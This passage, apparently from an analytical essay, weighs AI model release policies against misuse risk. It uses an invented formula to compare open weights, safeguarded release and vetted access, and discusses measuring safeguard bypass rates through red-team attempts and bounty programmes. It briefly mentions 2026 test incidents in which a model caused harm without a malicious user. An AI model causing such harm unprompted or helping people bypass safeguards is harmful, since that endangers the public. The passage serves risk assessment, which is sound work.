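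The table also depends on where the developer sets the limit. In the chemistry test in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored at least 70%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. If scores above 60% count as dangerous, both OpenAI models belong in the bottom row, and GPT-4o should not be on sale because it complied too often. If the limit is 80%, all four models might be suitable for release. Bowen and colleagues call their 60% limit arbitrary and use it only to show how the method works.

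One objection to running both tests is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals hardly matter, and if it reliably refuses, its abilities may not matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that running the other test as well helps with planning. Refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more dangerous one, and a capability test shows how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. The reply is a stronger argument for the capability test, because its result could become relevant the day after release if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model.

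Bowen and colleagues also want tests of how easily people can get around the safeguards. Even with all these results, a decision-maker would not know how many attackers have access or what those attackers can already do with other models.

### A worked example

A simple formula combines all these factors. Every number in this example is invented.

Expected successful attacks a year = A × b × u

A is the number of serious attempts each year by people with access to the model, b is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and u is how much the model raises the probability of success compared with existing tools.

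Suppose A is 500 and u is 0.002, which means the model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. If nothing blocks the attempts, b is 1 and the result is 500 × 1 × 0.002, or one additional successful attack a year. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, b is 0.01 and the result is 0.01 additional attacks a year, or one a century on average. If a society tolerates only 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years, b can be at most 0.001, so the safeguards would have to stop at least 99.9% of attempts.

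Limiting access lowers A. If only vetted users get the model, there might be five serious attempts a year, by dishonest employees or thieves with stolen accounts. With nothing blocked, the result is 5 × 1 × 0.002, or 0.01, the same as for the public version with safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. If the vetted version also blocks 90% of attempts, the result falls to 0.001.

A rival model lowers u without making the world safer. Suppose attackers can already use a rival that is almost as helpful, so the new model adds only 0.0001 to their chance of success. A general release that blocks 99% of attempts then adds 0.0005 attacks a year.

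Publishing the weights raises b to 1, because users can remove the safeguards. Release then adds one attack a year without the rival, or 0.05 attacks a year beyond those the rival already makes possible.

Applying the four rules requires a few more invented settings. The fixed limit forbids any release if u is above 0.001, and does not count the rival as an existing tool. Above the same level, the trigger requires safeguards that stop 99% of attempts if the model is released to the public, or identity checks and monitoring if it is released only to vetted users. Both risk limits are 0.001 attacks a year, but only the marginal-risk limit counts the rival as an existing tool.

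| Release | Attacks a year, ignoring the rival | Attacks a year, added to the rival's | Fixed limit | Trigger | Residual-risk limit | Marginal-risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 1 | 0.05 | No | No | No | No |
| General release, 99% blocked | 0.01 | 0.0005 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vetted users, nothing blocked | 0.01 | 0.0005 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vetted users, 90% blocked | 0.001 | 0.00005 | No | Yes | Yes, just | Yes |

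The four rules agree only about open weights. If an equally capable open model were already available, u would be zero and the marginal-risk limit would allow the release, so the rules would disagree there too.

The trigger allows a general release at ten times the residual-risk limit because its 99% requirement ignores the number of attempts. With 50 attempts a year instead of 500, the same safeguards would meet both rules. The fixed limit also ignores the number of attempts, so it withholds the model from everyone, including legitimate users, whether there are five potential attackers or 500.

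### What the average leaves out

The formula treats b as constant, but safeguards can fail suddenly. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a bypass becomes public and raises b to 1 for the whole year. The expected number of attacks from the general release is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, which is about 0.06. This is about six times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the 5% chance of a public bypass.

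Improving the everyday safeguards would hardly help. Even if they stopped every attempt in a normal year, the bad years would still contribute 0.05, fifty times the tolerated level. A faster response would help much more. If the developer closed the bypass within a month, the total would fall from 0.06 to about 0.014. Clymer and colleagues' simulation suggests that the true figure could be lower for slow attacks, since some attackers would lose access before they finished.

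Multiplying three averages can also hide a correlation between the quantities. Suppose the five attempts that get past the safeguards each year come from unusually skilled people, for whom the model adds 0.02 instead of 0.002. The expected number of attacks is then 0.1, ten times the original estimate, although the averages for all 500 attempts haven't changed.

The formula counts attacks regardless of size, so a stolen database counts as much as an epidemic. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply by the harm from each successful attack. The formula also leaves out the model's benefits, such as helping defenders repair flaws, and any harm the model does without a malicious user, as in the test incidents of 2026.

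### Which inputs anyone can measure

Developers can measure b better than the other two, at least for the people they hire to attack their safeguards. Showing with 95% confidence that b is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 consecutive failed attempts. Anthropic's private reward programme received 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 without a bypass, which would put b below about 0.0015 if the submissions were independent and typical of real attackers. They probably weren't, because participants reuse methods and a criminal has more time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that such tests measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

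For vetted users, b and A also depend on how often identity checks admit the wrong person, thieves take over accounts, and monitoring misses misuse. Anterola and colleagues say regulators would need audits to measure these rates. They calculate that trusted access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added cyber damage below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves, so they offer this figure as a target for audits, not as evidence that any existing programme meets it.

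Uplift trials measure u most directly, but they are far too small to detect an effect like the one in the example. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 0.2%, about 1,500 people would have to use it in a trial for a 95% chance of even one success. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants in total. Researchers also can't ethically let people complete a real attack, so they must use harmless substitutes. Capability evaluations are cheaper and show whether u could be large, but they don't give its value.

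A is the hardest input to measure. Even for cybercrime, which is common enough to leave records, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Serious attempts at biological attacks are much rarer. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, so a credible estimate would need information from both.
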